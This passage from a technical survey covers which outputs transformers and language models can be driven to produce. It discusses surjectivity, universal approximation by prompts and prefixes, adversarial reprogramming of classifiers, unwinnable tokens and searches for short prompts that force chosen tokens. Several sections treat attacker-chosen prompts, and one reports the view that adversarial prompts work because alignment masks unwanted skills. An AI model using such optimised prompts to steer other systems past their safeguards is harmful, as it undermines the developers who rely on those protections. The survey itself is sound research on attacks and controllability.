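The theorem does not extend to everything called linear attention. *Bridging the Divide* (Han, Pu et al., 2024) analyses a version in which the layer divides by the sum of the weights. If the weights are non-negative, its outputs are again averages.

Growth conditions also appear in work on neural operators, networks whose inputs and outputs are functions instead of lists of numbers. *Globally injective and bijective neural operators* (2023) gives conditions under which adding a nonlinear term to an invertible linear map produces a surjective layer. One condition, coercivity, requires a combination of the linear map and the nonlinear term to grow fast enough for large inputs.

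### Normalising after the residual sum

The original transformer computed norm(x + f(x)), an arrangement called post-normalisation. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), pre-normalisation replaced it as the standard because post-normalised models were unstable to train. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) proposes a way to use post-normalisation again in very deep networks.

A post-normalised layer cannot produce every vector, because its last step fixes the length. For LayerNorm in three dimensions, with γ = (1, 1, 1), β = 0 and the usual rescaling to length √d, outputs lie on a circle of radius √3 in the plane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. In general, γ stretches this shape into an ellipsoid inside a hyperplane, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes, and β shifts it. RMSNorm does not subtract the average, so its ellipsoid is not confined to a hyperplane. Both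 surfaces have zero volume. However, losing the length matters little for greedy decoding, as with the final normalisation in GPT-style models.

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a layer can almost always reach the whole ellipsoid if f is a GeLU network without offsets whose layers all have the same width. Near zero, GeLU roughly halves its input. With two layers, each followed by GeLU, x + f(x) is therefore close to (I + W₂W₁/4)x when x is short. This matrix is invertible for almost all weights, so the outputs of x + f(x) cover a small ball around zero. The ball contains vectors in every direction, and normalisation discards their length, so normalising the ball produces the whole ellipsoid.

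The result does not carry over to a stack of such layers, because the second layer receives only vectors from the first layer's ellipsoid. The proof requires inputs near zero, but if γ is all ones and β is zero, these vectors all have length √d. Jiang and Haghtalab leave this case open.

With the same γ and β, the ellipsoid is a sphere. If f(x) is shorter than √d for every x on the sphere, then the entries of x + t·f(x) are never all equal as t goes from 0 to 1, so norm(x + t·f(x)) changes continuously from the identity into the actual layer. The layer therefore has degree 1, like the identity, and reaches every point on the sphere. So does any stack of such layers. If f(x) can be longer, the layer may miss parts of the sphere. For example, if f(x) = v − x for some fixed vector v, the layer returns norm(v) for every input.

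### What a failing region implies for a trained network

The proofs for ReLU, GeLU and softmax attention do not establish whether trained weights make some outputs unreachable. Finding an all-positive row in a given network is easy, but ruling out every other kind of failure is hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is surjective is NP-hard, even when the network has only two inputs.

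A network that cannot reach every output may still reach all the dangerous ones. Suppose one output entry sets the speed of a motor, and speeds above 10 are unsafe. A floor at −5 excludes no unsafe speed. A row of negative weights would give a ceiling, but the ceiling excludes every unsafe speed only if it is 10 or lower, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

A layer that cannot reach every output also does not by itself prevent the whole network from doing so, unless it is the last layer. In a pre-normalised transformer, the residual connection makes reachable any outputs that softmax attention and GeLU networks miss on their own.

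### One-to-one and onto

A function is one-to-one, or injective, if different inputs always give different outputs. A layer with more output dimensions than input dimensions can be injective, but it cannot be onto, because its outputs have zero volume in the larger space by the dimension argument.

For example, the layer that maps x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) sends 3 to (3, 0) and −2 to (0, 2). Subtracting the second number from the first recovers x, so no two inputs share an output. But the layer never produces (1, 1) or any pair with a negative number. If the next layer does the subtraction, the two layers together return x, so they are surjective even though the first layer is not.

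This construction uses two outputs per input, the fewest that can make a ReLU layer one-to-one. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, uses the fact that a random layer with n inputs is one-to-one exactly when at least n units are active in every input direction. A unit that is active for u is inactive for −u, so having n active units in both directions requires at least 2n units. Xie proves that for large n, the probability that a random layer is one-to-one jumps from near 0 to near 1 at a fixed ratio of outputs to inputs. This ratio is between 4 and 7, and numerical estimates put it near 6.698. By those estimates, a random layer with 1,000 inputs would need about 6,700 units, while the paired construction needs 2,000. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that checking whether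 a particular layer is one-to-one is hard in the worst case.

The opposite combination also occurs: the layer x − 4x/√(x² + 1), with its three pre-images of 0.5, is onto but not one-to-one.

The results on surjective and one-to-one attention concern different maps, so they do not conflict, even though they can seem to favour opposite designs. The surjectivity theorems concern the map from all input vectors to all output vectors, whereas Han and colleagues hold the keys fixed and study the map from a query to its attention weights. They prove, under mild conditions, that this map is one-to-one for softmax attention but not for the linear attention they analyse. When they made softmax attention in an image classifier give some different queries the same weights, accuracy fell from 72.2 per cent to 70.6 or 69.9, depending on the method.

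Whether a whole transformer is one-to-one depends on the allowed inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that typical language models contain steps that are not one-to-one on all vectors, such as normalisation, which gives x and 2x the same output. But text gives only countably many inputs, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a transformer with randomly initialised weights is almost surely one-to-one on them.

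## Can inputs make a fixed network compute any function?

Surjectivity concerns one output at a time, but one can also ask about control over a whole function. Suppose an attacker or developer chooses part of the input, such as the opening of a prompt, and a user supplies the rest, called the query. Which functions of the query can the network be made to compute by choosing the right opening?

Making a fixed network compute any function is harder than making it produce any output, because the same opening has to give the right output for every query. Take a network that computes p + x, where p is the opening and x is the query. For any one query, we can choose p to get any output we like. For example, p = 5 gives 7 when the query is 2. But changing p only changes the constant that the network adds, so no p makes it return 0 for every query or double every query.

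### Universal approximation

The best-known theorem about what neural networks can compute does not answer this question, because it allows the weights to be chosen separately for each function. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) states the 1993 version, which covers networks with one hidden layer and a non-polynomial nonlinearity. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain, and every error ε > 0, some choice of weights and number of hidden units keeps the network within ε of f everywhere on the domain. This fails for polynomial nonlinearities because they limit the degree of the output. If the nonlinearity has degree 3, for instance, the network's output has degree at most 3, however many units it has.

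The weights depend on f and ε, so the theorem describes a family of networks. A single network in that family may produce very few different outputs. For example, if all its output weights are zero, it returns the same number for every input.

Petrov instead fixes the network's weights before choosing the function to approximate. The network is a *universal in-context approximator* for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every ε > 0, some prompt makes the network approximate that function to within ε. A smaller ε may require a longer prompt, but not a larger network.

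### Prompts as lookup tables

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), an early attempt at such a result, constructs a transformer in which prompts can select any function from a class of functions with limited slope. Petrov objects that the construction in effect lists all the functions at a precision chosen in advance, and that higher precision needs a deeper network with different weights.

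Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) removed this dependence in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. They proved that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere when a prefix of freely chosen vectors is placed before the query. The prefix works as a table of the function's values at stored points. For a query x and a stored point p, both of length 1, |x − p|² = 2 − 2x·p, so a larger inner product means a smaller distance. Attention therefore gives most weight to the stored points nearest the query, and the output is an average of the function's values there. A finer table needs a longer prefix but the same weights. For functions from sequences to sequences, the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The proof uses weights built by hand and needs vectors that can be scaled to any length, and normalisation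 layers hinder this scaling.

The weights can also be random. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study one softmax attention layer that nobody has trained. They choose n points xᵢ with function values yᵢ and look for a prompt that makes the layer compute

Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²)

Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and h sets how far each stored point's influence extends. Suppose the function is x², the stored points are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and h is 0.1. For the query 0.3, the point 0.25 gets 86 per cent of the weight and the point 0.5 gets 13 per cent. The output is about 0.087, close to the correct 0.09.

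Attention weights are also exponentials divided by their sum, but for a given prompt vector the exponent is linear in the query, whereas |x − xᵢ|² is quadratic. Expanding the square gives |x|² − 2x·xᵢ + |xᵢ|². The quadratic term |x|² is the same for every stored point, so it cancels in the division. If the query has d entries, each prompt vector has to satisfy d + 2 linear equations: d for the term x·xᵢ, one for the constant |xᵢ|² and one for the value yᵢ. If the layer has at least d + 2 dimensions and its weights are random, these equations have a solution with probability 1.

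The layer also gives some weight to the query itself, which is the one remaining disturbance. Adding a constant β to the exponents of all prompt vectors reduces this weight by a factor of e^β relative to theirs, but requires longer vectors.

For functions with limited slope on a two-dimensional surface, the mean squared error falls roughly as 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many prompt vectors. The magnitude of these vectors grows roughly as √n. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) also derives a prompt length that grows as a power of 1/ε, with a smaller power for smoother functions. Other universality proofs require far longer prompts. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calculates that one of them needs a prompt longer than 10^(10^640) to memorise just two input-output pairs.

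In trained models, adding vectors to the prefix stops helping at much shorter lengths. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) reports that performance improved as the prefix grew to about 200 vectors for summarising text and 10 for turning tables into text, then dropped slightly.

Hsu and Lai also searched for prompts by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts did slightly better than the constructed ones. When the embedding and output maps were random too, training learned nothing useful, although the constructed prompts still worked well. They attribute this to attention exponents too large for gradient methods to handle. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a similar failure in a GPT-2 model with random weights, where trained prefixes barely beat always guessing the most common class. We cannot tell whether training missed a good prefix or none exists, because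 Hsu and Lai's theorem does not cover GPT-2. It applies to a network with a single layer and no residual connections, normalisation or per-position networks.

### Prompts as programs

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use ordinary tokens instead of freely chosen vectors. They built one transformer with a 23-token vocabulary and proved that it is Turing-complete under prompting. This means some prompt exists for every function a computer can compute that makes the transformer compute that function, for inputs of any length.

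The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. An instruction can move a tape's head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit, or halt. The transformer executes the program step by step and writes each step into its reply. This record is its only memory, so it has to reconstruct the machine's state from it at every step. For example, a head's position is the number of right moves minus the number of left moves. Attention can then find earlier steps with the head at the same position, and these determine what the cell contains. A computation that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes on the order of t·log t steps here.

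The construction replaces softmax with hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. The transformer must therefore compute scores precisely enough to separate the highest from the rest. For a text of L tokens, the proof guarantees only a gap on the order of 1/L⁵ between the highest score and the next. At 1,000 tokens this is about 10⁻¹⁵, while neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The number of bits required grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but hardware uses a fixed number of bits.

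Turing completeness also does not make the transformer surjective onto texts. The transformer can compute every answer, but it writes the record of the steps first and then the answer between two marker tokens, so no valid program makes it reply with the answer alone.

### Very short and very long text prompts

Qiu and colleagues were free to design their transformer, but *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what text prompts can do for any fixed softmax transformer. With a finite vocabulary, attention scores are bounded, so no token can get more than a fixed multiple of another token's attention weight. How much a group of tokens can influence the output therefore depends on the group's share of the text.

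If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, it may change the beginning of the answer, but its effect on the average loss per token fades as the answer continues and the prompt becomes a smaller share of the context. If the prompt is much longer than the query and the answer, the model gives a particular answer nearly the same probability for all queries with the same length and last token.

Yu and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the universality proofs, because those proofs use freely chosen vectors or specially built transformers. The constructions support this explanation. Hsu and Lai's query is a single vector in the last position, so a long prompt cannot dilute its effect. Hardmax attention can put all its weight on one token however long the text is.

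In practice, the limits may apply only to very long prompts, because they depend on the model's weights. If attention scores range from −10 to 10, a single token can outweigh almost 500 million others. Yu and colleagues prove a complexity result that applies at more ordinary lengths. Deciding whether any prompt of limited length elicits a given answer is NP-complete, even for one query and greedy decoding.

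### What a prefix cannot change

Prefix tuning puts vectors before the text at every layer and trains them by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. A prefix can have the same effect as any prompt, so limits on what prefixes can do also apply to prompts.

Petrov derives such a limit for a single attention layer. Suppose a position gives weight a to one prefix vector s. All its other weights shrink by the factor 1 − a. If three words had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half, they now have 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With V as the layer's value matrix, the result is

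new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × Vs

The prefix moves the layer's output towards one fixed vector, and the text affects only how far it moves. No prefix can make the third word count for more than the first in this layer. A prefix can do this in later layers, because it has changed their inputs.

Petrov tested the consequences on small transformers. A one-layer model learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91 per cent accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 per cent accuracy, but training only a prefix gave zero. Another model was trained on four tasks (sorting in either order, adding one and adding two) with no indication of which to perform. With a trained prefix for each task, it performed all four with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

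With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks also performed two of them in sequence, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy. But it reached only 1 per cent on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a smaller model, a prefix of 12 vectors scored zero on this new task, while a change to the weights with the same number of adjustable numbers scored 92 per cent.

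These failures are compatible with universality, because the universal constructions do not need to change how the words of the query attend to one another. They rely on the query's attention to the prefix, which stores the function, and on weights that can read it. The failures also do not prove that no suitable prefix exists, since in Hsu and Lai's work, gradient descent missed prompts that their formula could supply. Impossibility has been proved for weaker models. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* shows that, under some assumptions, there are data sets that no prompt can make a transformer with one layer and one head memorise.

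*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of prompting in Bayesian terms. A network trained on many tasks behaves like a predictor that assigns each task a probability and updates these probabilities using the evidence in the prompt. Suppose the training data contain only coins that land heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. Whatever tosses the prompt contains, the ideal predicted chance of heads on the next toss is a weighted average of 20 and 80 per cent. No prompt can raise it to 90 per cent, but changing the network's weights can. A real network only approximates this ideal predictor, and may depart from it when given prefix vectors unlike anything in training.

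### Adversarial reprogramming

Part of an image classifier's input can also act as a program. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced this attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They place a small picture of a handwritten digit inside a larger image and fill the rest with a pattern that is the same for every digit. A classifier trained to recognise objects processes the whole image, and a fixed table translates its object labels into digits, so a kind of fish might stand for 0. Gradient descent adjusts the pattern while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

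The attack worked on trained classifiers, and standard defences against adversarial inputs did little to stop it. It worked much worse on the same classifiers with random weights. This suggested that the original training matters, but the paper also raises the possibility that the random weights were simply badly scaled.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found support for the second explanation. They could reprogram untrained networks too, as long as the layers that rescale values across a batch of inputs had suitable starting values. They also proved that a random two-layer ReLU network can be reprogrammed to reach arbitrarily high accuracy on a new task if it has no more hidden units than inputs. The theorem applies to data made of two-valued entries, drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the class.

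Linear algebra suggests why the width condition helps. Adding a pattern p to the input x changes the values that enter the hidden units from Wx to Wx + Wp. If W has no more rows than columns, then for almost all random W, we can make Wp any vector we want by choosing p. A pattern can therefore push any chosen units far below zero, where ReLU switches them off, and leave on only units whose sum happens to approximate the new task.

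Training can make reprogramming fail. Englert and Lazić prove that this can happen in a simpler setting, where two training inputs have a positive inner product exactly when they belong to the same class. But training seems to have helped the attack on the large image classifiers, so we can't predict from either result whether reprogramming would work on another trained network.

### From functions back to single outputs

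A universal in-context approximator can also come close to any single output in its range, because the target function may be a constant. The example p + x shows that the converse is false. Pre-normalised transformers are surjective with any weights, including trained ones, but the theorem does not guarantee that one prompt works for all queries.

No comparable theorem shows that inputs can make a deployed model compute any function. The universality proofs use weights built for the purpose, or a single random layer without the usual components. Petrov leaves open whether gradient descent can produce a universal in-context approximator and whether models trained on internet text are universal. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that a suitable prefix may be impractical to learn even when it provably exists.

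But an attacker rarely needs an arbitrary function, and the model may already be able to write a harmful reply. Petrov's prefixes failed to add new skills but were good at selecting ones the model had learned in training. Petrov therefore sees the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that current alignment methods mask unwanted skills instead of removing them.

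## Which words and sentences can a text prompt elicit?

To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of its last vector and a stored vector for that token. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Some models also add a constant, called a bias, to each token's score. Greedy decoding then picks the token with the highest score.

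Without biases, token t scores higher than token i when the last vector lies on t's side of a flat boundary through the origin. The region where t scores higher than every other token is therefore an intersection of half-spaces. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) finds a vector in this region by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving to the nearest point of a half-space that does not yet contain the vector. Doubling the last vector doubles every score, so only its direction determines which token scores highest.

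### Tokens that can never win

Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth has (0.2, 0.1). For a last vector (x, y), the best score among the first four is the larger of |x| and |y|. The fifth token scores 0.2x + 0.1y, which is at most 0.3 times that best score. So its score is below the best for every last vector except (0, 0), where all five tie.

The fifth token cannot outscore all the others because its vector lies inside their convex hull, a square with its corners on the axes. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the corners. For example, (0.2, 0.1) is 0.55 times (1, 0) plus 0.35 times (−1, 0) plus 0.1 times (0, 1). The token's score is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves the general result that a token inside the hull is never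 more probable than the most probable token on it.

Conversely, if a token's vector lies outside the hull of the others, a flat boundary separates it from them. A last vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the token's side, gives the token the highest score.

Random sampling can still produce a token that is never the most probable. In the example, the fifth token's probability peaks at about 21 per cent, near the last vector (0.4, 0.2), where the token (1, 0) has a probability of 28 per cent.

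### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its last vector has entries. A translation model might have 30,000 tokens and vectors with about 1,000 entries. Those 1,000 or so numbers determine 30,000 scores, one for each token, so most combinations of scores are impossible. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck, after the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities.

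*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains that the model can therefore produce only some probability distributions. If the true distribution is not among them, training favours the one with the lowest loss. In the earlier toy model, where A, B and C have the embeddings −1, 0 and 1, the square of B's probability always equals the product of the other two. The model can give A, B and C the probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, but not 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

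The bottleneck also limits how a model can rank tokens. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, give an example with four tokens and two dimensions, where only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. They call a token unargmaxable if it can never rank first.

Every token can win in some models with a bottleneck. For example, if 30,000 token vectors lie at different points on a circle, each is a corner of the hull, so a last vector with only two entries can give any of them the highest score.

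### How often real models have unwinnable tokens

Grivas and colleagues checked 7 language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and 143 translation models. For each token, they searched for a last vector that gives that token the highest score, starting with the token's own vector. If another token scored highest, they reflected the vector across the boundary where the two tokens tie, repeating this up to 2,500 times. If the search still failed, they used linear programming, which either finds a suitable vector or proves that none exists within the allowed range.

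None of the language models had an unwinnable token, but thirteen translation models did, all from the same collection of 32. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were recognisable word stems, one of them "erecti", and a model can still write words containing these stems by combining other tokens. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and again found no unwinnable tokens.

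The number of dimensions probably explains why so few tokens are unwinnable. In a high-dimensional space, nearly every point in a random set is a corner of the hull. For 10,000 random token vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no unwinnable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. Trained vectors are not random, however, and the tokens that were unwinnable or hard to check were mostly rare ones. The language models in these counts are also several years old, but anyone with a newer model's final-layer weights can repeat the test.

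A developer could prevent a forbidden word's token from ever scoring highest by moving its vector inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors. But this would do little to stop the model from writing the word, because vocabularies usually contain shorter tokens that can spell it.

### Which tokens a surjective network can produce

Jiang and Haghtalab's condition is that a token's vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other token's vector. This is sufficient but not necessary for the token to score highest for some last vector. Suppose there are only two tokens, with vectors (1, 0) and (2, 5). The first fails the condition, because its inner product is 1 with itself and 2 with the other. But it scores highest when the last vector is (1, −1), where the scores are 1 and −3. A token can score highest exactly when its vector lies outside the convex hull of the other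 tokens' vectors. Since a pre-normalised transformer can produce every last vector, each such token is elicited by some list of input vectors.

The final normalisation in GPT-style models prevents one from scaling up the last vector until a token's probability approaches 1. Whether it also changes which tokens can win depends on its type:

- RMSNorm limits the length of the vector but still allows every direction, as long as none of its trained weights is zero. Without biases, the same tokens can win as before.
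- LayerNorm also subtracts the average, which removes one dimension out of hundreds or thousands. Its trained offset β adds a fixed amount to each token's score, so it acts as a bias.

With biases, the length of the last vector can affect which token wins. If the token (0.2, 0.1) has a bias of 0.5 and the other four have none, it wins at (0, 0) and for some other short vectors, but for none longer than about 1. If normalisation fixed the length at 2, the token could again never win. A final LayerNorm can therefore exclude a token that would win if the last vector had a different length.

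### Feeding outputs back into the network

The results so far cover one pass through the network, but writing a sentence takes one pass per token. Jiang and Haghtalab prove a negative result for a simplified version of this process, in which the network's output vector itself becomes the next input.

Let b₁ be the output at the last position. We append b₁ to the input list, run the network again, and call the output at the new position b₂. A pre-normalised transformer moves each position's vector by at most a constant C, which depends only on the weights. The input at the new position is b₁, so b₂ lies within distance C of b₁. If b₁ is the zero vector, for example, b₂ has length at most C. Each vector could take any value on its own, but many pairs (b₁, b₂) are impossible, so the two-step process is not surjective, whatever the weights.

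This does not by itself rule out any sequence of two words. Without biases, a token's winning region contains arbitrarily short vectors. Suppose C is 0.5 and we want the token (1, 0) followed by (−1, 0). The vectors (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) select these tokens and are 0.4 apart, which is less than C.

Real language models also differ in that they feed back the embedding of the chosen token instead of b₁. By the same argument, b₂ then stays within C of that embedding, which could exclude a sequence if C were small. For example, if the model reads the first token as (1, 0) and C is 0.5, the next output stays in the right half of the plane, where (−1, 0) never scores highest. In a trained model, though, C is the sum of worst-case bounds from every block, and the model has to move well away from the current token to predict a different one. The bound therefore probably excludes few sequences in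 practice, if any.

In an experiment with GPT-2, Jiang and Haghtalab chose an input vector for each position in turn and read each token from its own position, without feeding outputs back in. GPT-2 produced all 45 sentences they tried, including strings of up to 50 random words and sentences from 2025 news articles, which it could not have seen in training. They conclude that a model's ability to output a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence was in its training data, especially when the inputs are unusual. But the experiment does not show that GPT-2 would write these sentences in response to a prompt.

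Text prompts could elicit every winnable token even though they reach only a zero-volume set of last vectors. To elicit a token, a prompt only has to produce a last vector somewhere in that token's winning region, which has positive volume. A zero-volume set can have points in every such region, just as fractions have zero total length on the number line but every interval contains some. Whether prompts reach all the winning regions is an empirical question.

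### Prompting as a control problem

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi et al., 2023) treats a prompt as a control signal. The model starts from a fixed text, such as the beginning of an encyclopedia article. In the paper's experiments, the user may put a prompt of at most k tokens before this text. The reachable output set contains every continuation that the model itself writes immediately after the fixed text, under greedy decoding, given at least one such prompt.

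A model would be fully controllable if its reachable set contained every possible sequence of tokens for every given text. Nobody can check this directly, because there are infinitely many texts and sequences. Bhargava and colleagues instead define a measure for a data set of pairs of a given text and a desired output. A model is k-ε controllable on the data set if, for at least a share 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the desired output. For example, if prompts of up to 10 tokens succeed for 97 per cent of the pairs, then k = 10 and ε = 0.03. Unlike measures based on samples of ordinary requests, this one counts a success whenever any prompt works, however strange.

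They also prove a limit on how far a prompt can change the output of one attention head. At each position of the given text, the head's output is a weighted average, which they split into a part from the given text and a part from the prompt. The prompt can shrink the first part but cannot change its direction. If the first part has a component perpendicular to the desired output, the second part has to cancel it. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position,

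p > k · e^α · s · M / g

The quantities in this condition have the following meanings:

- p is the length of the perpendicular component when there is no prompt.
- k is the number of prompt tokens.
- M is the largest length of a prompt token's vector, and s is the most by which the head's value matrix can stretch a vector.
- e^α is an upper limit on the attention weight of one prompt token, before the head divides by the sum of all weights.
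- g is the total weight that the position gives to the given text, also before this division.

For example, suppose p = 3, e^α = 2, s · M = 1 and g = 10. The right-hand side is then 0.2k, so no prompt of fewer than 15 tokens can produce the desired output. With 15 or more, the theorem leaves the question open. A larger g excludes more outputs, because the given text then outweighs the prompt. (A remark in the paper's appendix suggests the opposite, but it contradicts the theorem.)

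The bound is likely to be very loose in real models. The exponent α is the largest vector length in the prompt times the largest in the given text times the largest stretch factors of the query and key matrices, divided by the square root of the key size. With vectors of length 64, stretch factors of 1 and keys with 128 entries, α is about 362, and e^α is about 10^157. Unless g is also enormous, the theorem rules out nothing for any prompt. It also covers only a single attention head without residual connections or per-position networks, and it concerns exact output vectors, whereas a token can be chosen by any output vector within a region.

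### The Falcon and Llama experiments

Bhargava and colleagues measured k-ε controllability on three language models that were current in 2023. The given texts were excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, and the desired output was always a single token. They tested the token that came next in the article, each of the model's 75 most probable next tokens, and tokens drawn uniformly at random from the model's whole ranking. The table shows how often they found a prompt of at most 10 tokens that produced the desired token.

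| Model | True next token | 75 likeliest tokens | Evenly drawn tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b | 97.16% | 89.39% | 46.43% |
| Llama-7b | 98.64% | 85.49% | not tested |
| Falcon-40b | 97.00% | 85.71% | not tested |

The first column is based on 5,000 pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second is based on only 25 different excerpts, or 10 for Falcon-40b. The last is based on 616 pairs.

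The evenly drawn tokens are the hardest test, because most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense after a given text. When the search succeeded, a token's original rank was only weakly related to how long the prompt had to be. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A token's low probability in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can elicit it.

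For the true next tokens, the share of failures fell roughly exponentially as the allowed prompt length grew from one token to ten. If this trend continued, slightly longer prompts would reach many of the remaining targets, but Bhargava and colleagues did not test this.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Anyone can confirm a successful search by running the model on the prompt it found, but a failed search may have missed a prompt that works. The 46.43 per cent figure is therefore a lower bound on the share of tested pairs that have a working prompt, and the true share could be as high as 100 per cent.

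The searches tried very few of the possible prompts. For prompts of 10 tokens, the algorithm ran 34 rounds of 768 candidates each, or about 26,000 in total. With a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^48 prompts of this length. The algorithm uses gradients to choose promising candidates, so it does much better than random guessing, but a failed search doesn't rule out that an untried prompt would work.

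They tried the whole vocabulary only for single-token prompts, so a failure there proves that no such prompt works. Trying every two-token prompt would take about 4 billion runs for each pair. Yu and colleagues' NP-completeness result suggests that there may be no fast general method for longer prompts.

The hull test can prove that no prompt can reach certain tokens. But it is unlikely to explain more than half of the evenly drawn targets, because unwinnable tokens were rare in the language models that Grivas and colleagues checked. Some of these targets may need longer prompts, and others a better search.

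### Longer outputs

Counting gives an upper limit on the share of long outputs that prompts of a given length can elicit. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10 prompts of 10 tokens and 50,000^11 possible outputs of 11 tokens. Prompts of 10 tokens can therefore elicit at most one in 50,000 of these outputs, and each further output token divides this limit by 50,000.

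Nearly all the excluded outputs are gibberish, because nearly all strings of tokens are, so the count does not show that any meaningful sentence is out of reach. The count also applies only to prompts of limited length. If a model reliably repeats text on request, a prompt slightly longer than the desired output can elicit that output. Jiang and Haghtalab note, however, that an attacker must then already know the text.

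Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive a similar limit for prompts made of freely chosen vectors. They assume that all entries lie between −r and r and that the model cannot distinguish values within the same interval of width ε. A prompt of m vectors with d entries each then has at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable versions. If V is the size of the vocabulary, there are V^n outputs of n tokens, so some outputs become unreachable once

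n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

Beyond this length, each extra token divides the reachable share by V. With d = 1,000, 2r/ε = 1,000 and V = 50,000, the length is about 640 output tokens per prompt vector. For text prompts, it is one output token per prompt token, because a token carries far less information than a freely chosen vector.

The limit also restricts random sampling. If a text has a probability above one half, each of its tokens has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding would produce the same text. Therefore, if greedy decoding cannot produce a text from any prompt, no prompt can give that text a probability above one half under sampling.

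Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models with up to 3 billion weights. They kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to look for a few prompt vectors that would make the model write a given book passage or string of random tokens exactly. In Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, searches using one to five vectors nearly always succeeded for texts up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate fell quickly. The length at which half the searches succeeded grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. This length was greater for book passages than for random strings, probably because the model can predict part of a passage by itself.

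Across seven models, the theoretical limit on output tokens per prompt vector was about 8 to 20 times what the searches achieved for book passages. Accounting for the shape of the region that the model's vectors occupy and for the unequal sizes of the tokens' winning regions narrowed the gap to between 5 and 11 times. The searches give only a lower bound, so better ones might close some of the remaining gap.

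They also argue that almost all texts beyond a certain length are unreachable, however long the prompt. Attention computes averages, so repeating a whole prompt does not change the result, apart from the effect of position information. Long prompts with nearly the same mix of vectors therefore have nearly the same effect. If mixes that are close enough always produce the same output, the model has only finitely many possible outputs.

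As evidence, they trained models to copy random strings of length up to 50 and then tested them on longer ones. As the strings got longer, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent at first, then dropped abruptly at a length that differed between models.

The theorem does not explain this drop well. Even with very coarse precision, where ε equals 2r, its formula gives a maximum above 10^300 tokens for a model with 1,000 dimensions. The models may not have learned to copy strings longer than those they were trained on. A failed copy also tests only one prompt, the string itself, and another prompt might have made the model write that string.

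## How much of an output range can ordinary requests cover?

Most people who want a particular output from a generative model ask for it, and correct the model if the result is wrong. Cheng and colleagues measured how much of an output range these requests cover, for properties such as the formality of a text or the number of objects in a picture. Their method draws requests at random from a distribution the experimenter chooses, whereas k-ε controllability counts a success if any short prompt works.

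### A conversation as a controlled system

In control theory terms, each user message after the opening is an input, and each reply is a new state of the system. A function called the readout turns each reply into a number. For formality, the readout is a separate neural network that scores text from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal).

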